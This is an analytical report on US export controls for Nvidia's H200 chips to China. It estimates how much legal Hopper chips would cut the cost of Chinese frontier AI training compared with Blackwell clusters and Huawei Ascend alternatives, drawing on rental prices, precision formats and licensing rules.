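# Would exporting Nvidia's Hopper chips to China speed up its frontier AI training, and by how much?

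## The chips, the export rules and the question

The H200 is a data-centre chip for artificial intelligence, designed by the American company Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It came out in 2024 as the best chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia has since released a faster generation, Blackwell. From 2022, American export rules kept full-strength Hopper chips out of China, at least by legal routes. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a matching licensing rule. The policy was halted in November 2026.

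Analysts have estimated how much such sales would speed up frontier training in China, meaning training models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their estimates differ partly because some analysts measure the price of a supercomputer, others a country's total computing power, and others the time a developer needs to reach a given capability.

The H200 is a generation old but may still be useful for frontier training. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Washington think tank Institute for Progress counted 18 Hopper-based machines among the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters of December 2025. It also noted that developers had used earlier generations for frontier training for about four years, which would keep Hopper relevant through 2026.

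### What an AI chip does

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To run the model, a chip multiplies tables of weights by other numbers that represent the text. Nvidia's chips have special circuits for this, called Tensor Cores. In each tick of the chip's clock, the first version multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third, which took 64 multiply-and-add steps (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Later versions take larger tables.

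Training repeats this over enormous amounts of text. The model predicts the next piece of text, and the software measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The chip works on many pieces of text at once, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory in many multiplications. Training speed is therefore usually limited by how fast the chip can calculate.

Inference, running the finished model for users, has two stages. In the "prefill" stage, the chip reads the whole query at once, and calculating speed is again the limit. In the "decode" stage, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has to fetch the weights from memory again for every token, so the processor is often idle while it waits for data. The limit in this stage is memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and processor each second.

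The H100 and the H200 calculate at the same speed, but the H200 has 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a specification page from a semiconductor research firm. The two chips are nearly equivalent for training, but Nvidia advertises the H200 as up to 1.9 times as fast for inference on one mid-sized model.

A single chip would take too long to train a frontier model, so developers connect thousands of them in a cluster. Each chip processes part of the text or runs part of the model, and the chips keep exchanging results over a fast network. A cluster can mix different types of chip. In June 2025 Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell GB200s. The Institute for Progress calculated that the Hopper chips, the H100s and H200s, supplied over 70% of its computing power.

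A buyer who can't get the strongest chip can therefore buy more of a weaker one. Matching 10,000 of Nvidia's B300s, a top Blackwell chip, takes about 22,700 H200s or about 152,000 H20s, the much weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China (calculated from the speeds in the table below). The extra chips need extra servers, cables and electricity, which raise the cost. The Institute for Progress estimated that an H200 training cluster would cost roughly 50% more than a B300 cluster with the same performance.

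A larger cluster of H200s can replace a Blackwell cluster only if its chips stay busy. Nvidia's fastest connection, NVLink, joins H200s in groups of eight and Blackwell chips in groups of up to 72. The Institute for Progress judged that most training does not need the larger groups, though some inference does.

### FP8 and FP4

Chips can store and multiply numbers at different precisions. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are formats that use 16, 8 and 4 bits per number. Using fewer bits allows more operations per second and takes less memory, but increases rounding error. Hopper chips can calculate in formats down to FP8, and Blackwell chips in formats down to FP4.

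According to the Institute for Progress' server figures, a B300 performs 4,500 trillion operations a second in FP8 and 13,500 trillion in FP4, against 1,979 trillion for an H200 in FP8. One B300 therefore has the computing speed of 2.3 H200s, or 6.8 if the developer can use FP4.

As of December 2025, the Institute for Progress found no sign that anyone was training models in 4-bit formats at scale. Most models still trained in 16-bit formats, and research from about a year earlier had found that 7 to 8 bits gave the best balance of speed and accuracy. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS used 4-bit numbers but mixed them with higher-precision ones, so it did not use the fast FP4 circuits. Google and Anthropic relied on other chips, which did not support 4-bit training. However, Nvidia's early tests of its own 4-bit format, on a small model of 12 billion weights, showed no significant loss of quality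 compared with FP8.

Hopper's disadvantage is a bit smaller in inference. An H200 can store weights in FP4 and convert them to FP8 for the calculation, which halves the data it has to fetch. This captures most of the benefit of FP4 in the decode stage, where fetching data is what limits speed.

FP8 was thus a fair yardstick for training in late 2025. It flatters Hopper more with every developer who learns to train in FP4.

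### The chips side by side

The price ranges below come from *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), from the research institute Epoch AI. Nvidia publishes no price list, so the ranges are based on press reports, analysts' estimates and company statements. The bandwidth figures for the H20 and for Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main Chinese alternative, come from Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20*, and the H100 figure comes from Nvidia.

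| Chip | First sold | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | late 2022 | 1,979 | 3.35 | $22,000–35,000 |
| H800 (H100 for China) | late 2022 | 1,979 | — | $25,000–35,000 |
| H20 (cut-down Hopper for China) | February 2024 | 296 | 4.0 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H200 | 2024 | 1,979 | 4.8 | $22,000–32,000 (range shared with the H100) |
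| B300 | mid-2025 | 4,500 | 8.0 | $38,000–49,000 (as part of a GB300 system) |
| Ascend 910C | 2024, in small numbers | about 1,500–1,600 | 3.2 | about 12% below the H200 (implied) |

The Ascend row is the least certain. You et al. found no published 8-bit speed for the 910C and assumed it was twice the 16-bit speed. The price is calculated from two ratios in the Institute for Progress' report: the H200 has 32% more processing power than the 910C, but only 16% more per dollar. In the same report, the institute warns that Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than on paper because their software often malfunctions and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters.

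On these figures, the H200 computes 6.7 times as fast as the H20 (1,979 divided by 296). Tom's Hardware gets the same ratio for the H100. But *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), by the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights, puts the H200 at 13 times the speed of the H20 (3,958 divided by 296).

The 3,958 is a real Nvidia number, but in the H200 datasheet from Nvidia (2023) it carries the footnote "With sparsity". Hopper chips can skip some multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, and for a model in that pattern the peak speed doubles. "Dense" speed is the speed without the trick. The H20's 296 is a dense figure, so the 13 compares one chip with sparsity to another without it. Count both the same way and the ratio is 6.7 again. (The Institute for Progress wrote "almost 6x" in its summary, which is too low by its own specifications.)

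### H100-equivalents, stocks and flows

Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the usual definition, which divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. An H200 counts as 1, a B300 as 2.3, an Ascend 910C as roughly 0.8 and an H20 as 0.15.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents suits training fairly well but inference badly, because the measure leaves out memory bandwidth. For example, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* rated the H20 more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, but the H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100. A count of China's H100-equivalents will therefore understate what its H20s can do for chatbots and agents. The measure also leaves out Blackwell's support for FP4,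 a 4-bit number format, and the speed of the links between chips, so an H800 counts as a full H100 even though Nvidia slowed its links.

A total in H100-equivalents can be a stock, the computing power a country or the world has accumulated, or a flow, the amount it adds in a given period. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the flow, measured by the capacity of newly sold chips, doubles every nine months. At that rate of growth, the same shipment is a smaller share of China's stock each year, and a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing whether its base is a stock or a flow.

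### The rules, from October 2022 to January 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of chips fit for AI supercomputers. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market, including the H800. The H800 calculated nearly as fast as the H100, but Nvidia had cut the speed of its NVLink connection by about half to make large clusters less efficient. According to Tom's Hardware, by late 2023 it was clear that Chinese developers were training on H800s without much trouble.

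In October 2023 the administration therefore limited the speed of the chip itself. The new rule capped "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the format. It also capped performance per area of silicon. These limits ended legal sales of the H800. Nvidia then cut down the Hopper design to comply, and in February 2024 it began shipping the H20, which has much less computing power but retains strong memory.

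The Trump administration banned H20 sales in mid-April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of stock and purchase commitments. That summer, after a trade deal in which China eased exports of rare earth metals, the administration reversed course and promised licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly argued that H20s would keep Chinese developers tied to CUDA, Nvidia's software. Chinese regulators, however, told large technology companies to pause purchases during an investigation into possible tracking features and backdoors, which Nvidia denied having built. The regulators later barred imports of the chip.

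On 8 December 2025, about a month after refusing to let Blackwell chips go to China, Trump announced that the H200 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD could go, for a 25% fee to the US government, as a legal analysis on JD Supra recounts. The details followed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

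Before the rule, officials presumed they would deny a licence. Under the rule, they review applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. The B300 exceeds both, with a TPP of 36,000 even counting only its FP8 speed (arithmetic from the table). Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change shrinks the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That is a 6.7-fold reduction, which corresponds to the step from the H20 to the H200.

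The rule attaches conditions:

- **Volume.** The total sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The bureau applies this product by product, and counts from the product's launch to the date of the application.
- **American supply.** The exporter certifies that the sales will not delay any American order for advanced chips, nor divert factory capacity from chips of similar or better grade for American users.
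- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States checks every shipment there before export. It may test samples.
- **Users.** Military and weapons-related users may not have the chips or rent time on them, and the exporter lists the intended remote users in China and seven other places.

The volume cap is looser than a yearly quota of 50% would be. It allows one H200 to go to China for every two that have gone to American customers since 2024, and it does not require the exports to China to be spread over time. American buyers had mostly moved on to Blackwell by late 2025, so most of the allowance comes from past sales. The rule covers only direct exports from the United States, and the presumption of denial still applies to re-exports from third countries and to Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

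The 25% charge is a tariff, separate from the export rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a parallel increase in tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax these chips as imports because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and the testing requirement brings them into the United States first. TechInsights thought Nvidia might raise its prices enough to pass on the whole charge.

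In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, the bureau's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the sales as a way to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The conditions in the rule have a more measurable stated aim, which is to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The day before Trump's announcement, the Institute for Progress objected that H200 sales would give China computing power it could not get any other way.

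### Cost, quantity and time

Kessler and the Institute for Progress could both be right, because "how much do the exports help China?" is at least three questions.

The cost question is how much more a Chinese developer would pay to build a training cluster equal to a given American one, either with H200s or with whatever chips it could get otherwise. The answer is a percentage for a single cluster, and it doesn't cover how many such clusters anyone may build.

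Quantity is measured in H100-equivalents for China as a whole. It depends on how many licences Washington grants, how many chips Beijing lets in, and what Chinese developers would have used without the exports. An H200 that replaces a smuggled H100 or a chip rented in a Malaysian data centre adds less than one that replaces nothing.

Most people in the debate care about how many months the chips would save Chinese developers, which is also the hardest thing to estimate. The estimate depends on how many of the chips go to training and research rather than to serving users, and on how much faster a developer advances with, say, twice the computing power. Even a large increase in chips could save very few months if most of the new ones are used to answer customers' queries.

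## What a Hopper training cluster costs against a Blackwell one

The Institute for Progress's high-level estimate is that an H200 cluster costs 50% more than a B300 cluster with the same total FP8 speed. It published its inputs, so readers can redo the calculation by hand and see how much the 50% depends on each assumption. Some of the inputs have changed considerably since December 2025.

### The sum

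The institute started from eight-chip servers. The rents are the median prices cloud companies charge for one server, and a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations per second.

| Server | FP8 speed (petaFLOP/s) | FP4 speed (petaFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Median rent per hour | Maximum power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 36 | 108 | 64 | $41.24 | 15.1 |
| B200 | 36 | 72 | 64 | $35.40 | 14.3 |
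| H200 | 16 | none | 38.4 | $22.58 | 10.2 |

Since 36 divided by 16 is 2.25, a developer needs 2.25 H200 servers to replace one B300 server. Those H200 servers rent for $50.81 an hour, 1.23 times the B300 server's $41.24. The institute assumed that the ratio of purchase prices is the same. The H200 servers also draw about 23 kW, 1.52 times the B300 server's 15.1 kW. The institute assumed that switches and cables cost the same per chip for any chip, so networking costs 2.25 times as much for the H200 servers.

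Servers, networking and energy do not weigh equally in the bill. Using Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters that had trained frontier models, the institute took servers as 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster, the network between servers as 19% and energy as 10%. Multiplying each share by its ratio gives the cost of the H200 cluster, with the B300 cluster as 1:

| Component | Share of B300 cluster cost | H200 cost relative to B300 | Contribution |
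|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 0.71 | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Networking | 0.19 | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| Energy | 0.10 | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.45 |

The premium is therefore about 45%, close to the institute's "around 50%". The institute's model also adds a cost each time a growing cluster needs another layer of switches, which this simple calculation leaves out.

The network accounts for more than half of the premium, about 24 of the 45 percentage points, while servers account for 16 and energy for 5. The H200 is reasonably priced per operation, but a developer has to connect more than twice as many chips. Replacing 10,000 B300s in 1,250 servers would take about 2,800 H200 servers and raise the maximum power draw from about 19 to 29 megawatts (arithmetic from the server figures).

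The sum covers hardware and electricity, but not the larger building needed for 10 extra megawatts. It also leaves out salaries and data, which cost the same with either chip, so the percentage premium is smaller on a developer's whole budget than on its cluster.

### What a rent already includes

Cloud rents are a convenient stand-in for purchase prices because cloud companies publish them, but they include electricity and often networking. The institute takes the ratio of two rents and then adds a penalty for power and networking, so its calculation counts some of those costs twice.

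If server rents cover everything, the institute's data support 23% as a defensible estimate of the premium a developer would pay to rent 2.25 H200 servers in place of each B300 server. The rents may not cover everything, because the posted price of a single server doesn't necessarily include the fast network that a large training cluster needs. The double-counting is probably partial, which would put the premium between 23% and 45%.

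Actual purchase prices move the estimate in the other direction. The clearest example is the same institute's earlier calculation for a chip that never reached China.

### The B30A comparison

The B30A was a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia was reportedly preparing for the Chinese market. It would have had one processor die and four memory stacks, half as many of each as the B300, and so about half the speed at about half the price. Trump turned it down shortly before he approved the H200. In October 2025, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* put the premium for a B30A cluster at about 20%.

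This time the institute worked from purchase prices. Press reports put a B300 at around $53,000 and a B30A at $22,500. The institute estimated server prices from those of the previous generation's eight-chip servers. An H200 server cost about ten times as much as one H200, and an H20 server about 13 times as much as one H20. The multiple was higher for the cheaper H20 because the rest of the server costs much the same whichever chips go in. Applying the H200 multiple to the B300 and the H20 multiple to the B30A gave $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server.

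Two B30A servers replace one B300 server. Together they cost 1.1 times as much, need twice the networking and use 0.8 times the energy. Servers make up 71% of a B300 cluster's cost, networking 19% and energy 10%, so an equivalent B30A cluster costs 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24 times as much. Most of that 24% premium comes from the extra networking.

The two reports' figures, 20% and 50%, are not quite comparable, because one rests on purchase prices and the other on rents. The Institute for Progress also gave a purchase price for an eight-chip H200 server, $400,000 to $500,000 in May 2025. Using that price in the H200 calculation, and $530,000 for the B300 server, makes the H200 cluster 80% to 110% more expensive than the B300 cluster, about twice the published premium of 50%.

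That is probably too high. The H200 price dates from before the B300 was widely on sale, and sellers tend to mark down an old chip when a better one arrives. The B300 server price is an extrapolation. At the midpoints of later single-chip price ranges from You and colleagues, an H200 costs 62% as much as a B300, which gives a premium of 57%. Across the full ranges, the premium could be anywhere from 30% to 92%.

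At $530,000 per server, the servers in a cluster of 10,000 B300s would cost about $660 million, and the whole cluster would cost about $930 million by the institute's breakdown of cluster costs. A 45% premium would add roughly $420 million. The institute expected the Chinese government to pay at least part of such costs. In its export scenarios, it assumed subsidies of up to $15 billion, which it judged too little to close the gap with Blackwell.

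### Networking, tariff and wasted time

Assuming equal networking cost per chip is unfavorable to the H200. A slower chip has less data to send each second, so it could use a cheaper connection. If networking cost half as much per H200 as per B300, the total would fall from 1.45 to 1.24. No other single input the institute assumed affects the total as much.

The Institute for Progress assumed that the premium stays about the same when NVLink joins chips in larger groups. But industry experts told the institute that some penalty may appear in the largest pretraining clusters, those with well over 100,000 chips. (Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training.) An H200 cluster reaches that size sooner, because matching 50,000 B300s takes 112,500 H200s.

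This calculation also uses peak speeds, which no cluster sustains. If both clusters achieve the same fraction of their peak, the premium stays at 45%. If the H200 cluster achieves a 10% smaller fraction than the B300 cluster, the premium rises to about 62%. I see no strong reason to expect that from the chips themselves. An H200 server has 2.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth for each petaFLOP/s, against 1.8 for a B300 server, so its processors should spend slightly less time waiting for data. A shortfall would more likely come from the network or from the larger number of parts that can fail.

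The institute's calculation does not include the 25% charge on chips bound for China, which came later. If the charge raises the price of the whole H200 server by a quarter, the total rises from 1.45 to 1.67. If it applies only to the chips, which make up about 80% of the server's price under the institute's ten-to-one rule, the total is 1.63. Nvidia could absorb the charge, so that Chinese buyers paid no more than before, but its bargaining position was strong enough that it would probably pass at least part of the charge on to them.

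The H200's cost premium also depends on which Blackwell chip it is compared with. The institute uses the B300, but a B200 server is as fast in FP8 and rents for 14% less. By the same method, a B200 cluster costs about 11% less than a B300 cluster, which raises the H200's premium to 63%. An American developer who trains in FP8 and cares only about cost would not choose the B300, so the institute's comparison slightly understates the premium.

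### Prices in 2026

Renting chips became much more expensive during 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited figures from Ornn Data, a price tracker, that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described clusters as hard to rent.

A general rise doesn't change the premium, which depends only on the ratio between H200 and B300 rents. Several sources give both:

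- Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracked posted prices at 75 providers for the research firm AIMultiple and found November medians of $4.61 per chip-hour for the H200 and $9.32 for the B300.
- Akash Network, a cloud marketplace, quoted the same index for August, when the medians were $4.47 and $7.98.
- The cloud company Nebius raised its list prices to $5.40 and $9.50 from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. It was the company's second increase in three months, as CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* noted.
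- EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $6.88 and $10.85 for 28 November, from an index it did not name.

The table below puts each pair through the institute's sum. The column for renting alone assumes that the rent covers power and networking.

| Source and date | H200 rent per chip-hour | B300 rent per chip-hour | H200 cost, renting alone | H200 cost, full sum |
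|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, December 2025 | $2.82 | $5.16 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| Akash Network, August 2026 | $4.47 | $7.98 | 1.26 | 1.47 |
| Nebius list prices, October 2026 | $5.40 | $9.50 | 1.28 | 1.49 |
| Sarı, November 2026 | $4.61 | $9.32 | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| EconoTimes, 28 November 2026 | $6.88 | $10.85 | 1.43 | 1.59 |

The results scatter around the original one without a clear trend. In the week to 28 November, the H200 rent in the EconoTimes figures rose 14.7% while the B300 rent fell 5.7%, which moved the full sum from 1.41 to 1.59. The gap between B200 and H200 rents has also been unsteady. Tunguz, a venture investor, found that it shrank to $0.28 an hour in November 2025, when a lot of new supply came onto the market, and widened again to $1.80 by April 2026. The institute would have calculated a quite different premium if it had used that market's prices from the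 month before it published.

Posted rents also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). This affects the comparison because discounts vary by chip. In Sarı's data from early November, the median B300 price is $5.02 an hour when reserved for a fixed term and $9.32 on demand, while the H100 medians are $3.26 and $3.92. Reserved prices are more relevant to developers of frontier models, who mostly need chips for months at a time. Using the H100 price for the H200, the reserved prices give a total of 1.62. Sarı cautions that the reserved and on-demand medians come from different groups of providers, and the reservations vary in length.

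The main problem with using rents to compare training costs is that an H200 now rents for far more than an H100, although the two calculate at the same speed. On 28 November the H200 cost $6.88 an hour and the H100 $2.95. China has a similar gap. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese price report from September 2026, put a workable rent for an H200 server at about 134,000 yuan a month, when H100 servers in the Yangtze River Delta rented for at most 85,000. The higher rent pays for the H200's extra memory, which matters more for inference than for training. At the H100's rent of $2.95, and assuming the same power draw, a Hopper cluster costs almost exactly as much as a B300 cluster. H200 rents in 2026 partly reflect the chip's value for serving chatbots and agents, so they probably overstate what it costs as a training machine.

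Purchase prices would resolve some of this uncertainty, but there is little data from 2026. SMM's report has one quote of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server in China, and warns that a single quote does not establish the market price. For training in FP8, 50% is still a reasonable central estimate, but the figure could be as low as 20% or as high as 100%, depending on which prices one trusts.

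### If training moves to FP4

The premium is about the same for developers who still train in 16-bit formats. Epoch AI notes that a chip's peak speed usually halves when the number of bits doubles, so Hopper and Blackwell slow down by about the same factor. Blackwell's speed advantage grows in FP4, because a B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while an H200 gains no speed.

If a B300 server delivers 108 petaFLOP/s, a developer needs 6.75 H200 servers to replace it. The servers then cost 3.70 times as much, the network 6.75 times and the energy 4.56 times, so the whole cluster costs about 4.4 times as much. The Institute for Progress stated that an H200 cluster has 20% of the price-performance of a B300 cluster in this case, which would make it five times as expensive. The difference is probably due to rounding, because a cluster that costs 4.4 times as much has 23% of the price-performance.

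The sharpest difference between the H200 and the B30A is FP4 support. If developers switched to FP4, the H200's cost premium would rise from 45% to over 300%, because it can't calculate in that format natively. The B30A is a Blackwell chip and can, so its premium would stay near 20% whatever format developers choose.

Few developers would get the full factor of three. Training in low precision usually keeps some of the work in higher precision to protect the model's quality. Suppose half of the operations run in FP4 and the other half in FP8. The B300 cluster then finishes in two-thirds of the time it would take in FP8 alone (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 3), and the matching H200 cluster costs about 2.2 times as much. With 90% of the operations in FP4, it costs 3.6 times as much. Most of the damage to Hopper comes late, after developers have moved nearly everything to FP4. (This assumes that Blackwell can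 use its FP4 circuits for part of the work, which it could not do for GPT-OSS.)

When the institute wrote, it was unclear how soon this might happen. Several research groups besides Nvidia published promising results with 4-bit training in 2025, but industry experts told the institute that it was an open question whether developers could train large models purely in FP4 arithmetic. By Epoch AI's figures, which the institute reproduces, earlier number formats took three to four years to become widely adopted. FP8 arrived with Hopper in 2022, and in 2025 developers still trained most models in 16 bits. At the same pace, FP4 training would become common around 2028 or 2029.

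Averages may mislead here, because frontier developers have the largest bills and so the most to gain from moving early. OpenAI, xAI and Meta rely on Nvidia chips and could move early. The institute did not calculate the premium against a developer like Google, which trains on its own chips.

Even developers who succeed in training with FP4 may gain less than the factor of three suggests, because a 4-bit operation is less precise than an 8-bit one. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Huang's law, Nvidia's preferred measure of its own progress, for mixing formats from FP16 down to FP4, and calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement. If a model trained in FP4 needs more training to reach the same quality, the extra training uses up part of Blackwell's advantage.

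### Vera Rubin as the reference

Nvidia began shipping its next generation, Vera Rubin, in August 2026. American developers who build a cluster after that can compare the H200 with Rubin as well as with the B300, and the H200's cost premium is larger against Rubin if Rubin provides more training speed per dollar than the B300. If Rubin provides 1.5 times as much, an H200 cluster that costs 1.45 times as much as an equally fast B300 cluster would cost about 2.2 times as much as an equally fast Rubin cluster.

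That factor of 1.5 matches one year of the long-run trend. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which came out in 2016. That is an improvement of roughly 50% a year over nine years. The measure multiplies operations by bits, so it includes the benefit of Blackwell's 4-bit speed, and the gain would be smaller for someone who trains in FP8. A new chip can also miss the trend in its first year, when scarcity lets its seller charge more.

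Nvidia used to release a new generation of chips every two to three years and now releases one about once a year. The Institute for Progress expected this to shorten the time each generation is used for frontier training. The H200's premium therefore depends on the date as well as the number format. The 50% estimate applies to a period when the B300 was the newest chip for sale and much of the American fleet was still Hopper. A developer that already has an H100 cluster has no cost advantage over a Chinese developer with H200s, except for avoiding the tariff and whatever it saved by buying earlier.

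### The advertised 30x

Nvidia marketed the GB200, a Blackwell system that joins 72 chips through NVLink, as 30 times as fast as the H200. That figure is for a kind of inference that suits the GB200 unusually well, not for training, so it doesn't contradict a premium of only 50%.

Nvidia tested a mixture-of-experts model about the size of GPT-4. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". The model also had to answer each user quickly. To achieve that with a large model, an operator splits it across many chips, which must exchange data for every token they generate. The GB200's chips can do this over NVLink, while H200s in groups larger than eight depend on a slower network. Nvidia also ran the GB200 in FP4 and the H200 in FP8, and compared them chip for chip, without adjusting for price.

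The Institute for Progress removed these advantages one at a time:

1. It divided by 2 for the number format, since the GB200 is twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8.
2. It divided by 3.5 for the network. In Nvidia's results, the H200's output per chip dropped sharply each time the group grew past 8, 16 and 32 chips: from 24 tokens a second to 17, from 11.5 to 8.5, and from 5.5 to 3. Together these drops leave 29% of the original output, a loss of 3.5 times.
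3. It divided by 2.5 for price, on the grounds that the two chips offer similar memory bandwidth per dollar.

That leaves an advantage of about 1.7 times. The institute checked this against another Nvidia result, in which the B200 was 4.3 times as fast as the H200 when both ran in FP8 and neither was in a large NVLink group. Dividing 4.3 by 2.5 also gives about 1.7.

The second step is the most doubtful because it assumes that a Chinese operator could join H200s in large NVLink groups. Nvidia announced a Hopper system in 2023 that linked 256 chips this way, but it no longer appears to sell it, and the institute speculates that Nvidia has switched off the capability in software. The institute cites Google as a precedent for working around such limits. In 2020 Google joined 16 older A100 chips instead of the standard eight, but that is still far fewer than 64 or 72.

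The third step also favors the H200. At the institute's own rental prices, a Blackwell server costs 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as an H200 server, and dividing by those numbers instead of 2.5 gives Blackwell an advantage of 2.3 to 2.7 times. A GB200 rack may cost more per chip than an ordinary server, which would reduce that advantage.

Without large NVLink groups, the result depends on how fast the model has to answer. Nvidia's own figure for Blackwell's advantage fell from 30 times to 5 when each user received only four tokens a second, which the institute calls parity after adjusting for format and price. But that is very slow for a frontier model. Industry experts told the institute that 70 to somewhere in the 200s is normal, and that at normal speeds the H200 costs 2.5 to 5 times as much as Blackwell for the same output from a large mixture-of-experts model. They saw little or no penalty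 from the network for smaller models, or for "dense" ones, which use all their weights for every token. This is how the institute arrived at its range of 1 to 5 for inference.

Later measurements suggest that the top of that range is too low for some work. In February 2026, Nvidia's *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data* claimed that the GB300 has up to 50 times Hopper's performance and up to 35 times lower costs for AI agents. The 50 refers to output per megawatt (Bacudo, 2026, *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs*), and the lower cost applies to inference with quick responses. The data come from an outside benchmark that continuously tests hundreds of chips (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026, *InferenceX v2*). In June, Nvidia published a test with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in which the GB300 did 20 times as much agent work per megawatt as an H200 system, according to Wccftech's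 *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*.

The seller chose these figures, and "up to" refers to the most favourable point on a curve. But the claim of 35 times lower cost already accounts for price, so the institute's third adjustment can no longer explain it. A broader measure also favours newer chips, but by less. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. Newer chips are evidently better at running agents than their calculating speed alone would suggest.

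None of this changes the 50% figure for pretraining, because that work is limited by how fast the chips calculate and no user is waiting for a response. The effect on reinforcement learning is less clear. In this later stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts the model's weights according to which attempts succeed. Producing the attempts is inference, but no user is waiting for them, so the chips can run at the slower speeds that suit the H200 better. Long attempts still delay the next round of training, however. A developer that uses much of its computing power for reinforcement learning would therefore pay a premium for H200s somewhere between the training figure and the inference ones.

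## What Chinese labs would pay without legal Hopper chips

A Chinese developer with legal H200s would pay about 50% more than an American one with B300s. Without the exports, the Chinese developer still couldn't buy B300s at American prices. It would use Huawei's Ascend chips, older Nvidia chips, smuggled chips, or Blackwell chips rented in another country, so the 50% premium doesn't measure how much the exports save it.

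Nvidia offered the H200 to Chinese companies at $27,000 a chip in December 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Taps TSMC As China Demand For H200 Chips Hits Two Million*. The rest of an eight-chip H200 server costs roughly $55,000 by the Institute for Progress' rules of thumb for server prices, so the whole server costs about $271,000. An eight-chip B300 server cost about $550,000 in the United States in April 2026, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

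At these prices, and using the institute's weights for servers, networking and energy, a legal H200 cluster works out at 1.37 times the cost of an equally fast B300 cluster. If the 25% charge came on top of the $27,000, the ratio would be 1.52. Unless otherwise stated, the totals below use the same weights and the same $550,000 and $55,000 figures. Yuan prices are converted at 7.0 to the dollar up to mid-2026 and at 6.7 after that.

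### The Ascend 910C

The institute found that the H200 offers about 16% more processing power per dollar than the 910C, which implies a price of nearly $24,000 for the 910C if the H200 costs $27,000. Chinese buyers paid far less. The 910C cost about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026, according to Mint's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. *Huawei-Aktie*, a German financial news article, converts that to about $13,400. At that price, the 910C cost about 35% less per operation than the H200, based on the chips' rated speeds.

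A cluster needs more of them, though, and each needs a place in a server and on the network. A 910C cluster at the early 2026 price comes to 1.39, almost the same as the legal H200 cluster. By September a shortage of high-bandwidth memory had pushed the price above 110,000 yuan, which raises the total to 1.48. (This assumes that a 910C server draws as much power as an H200 server.)

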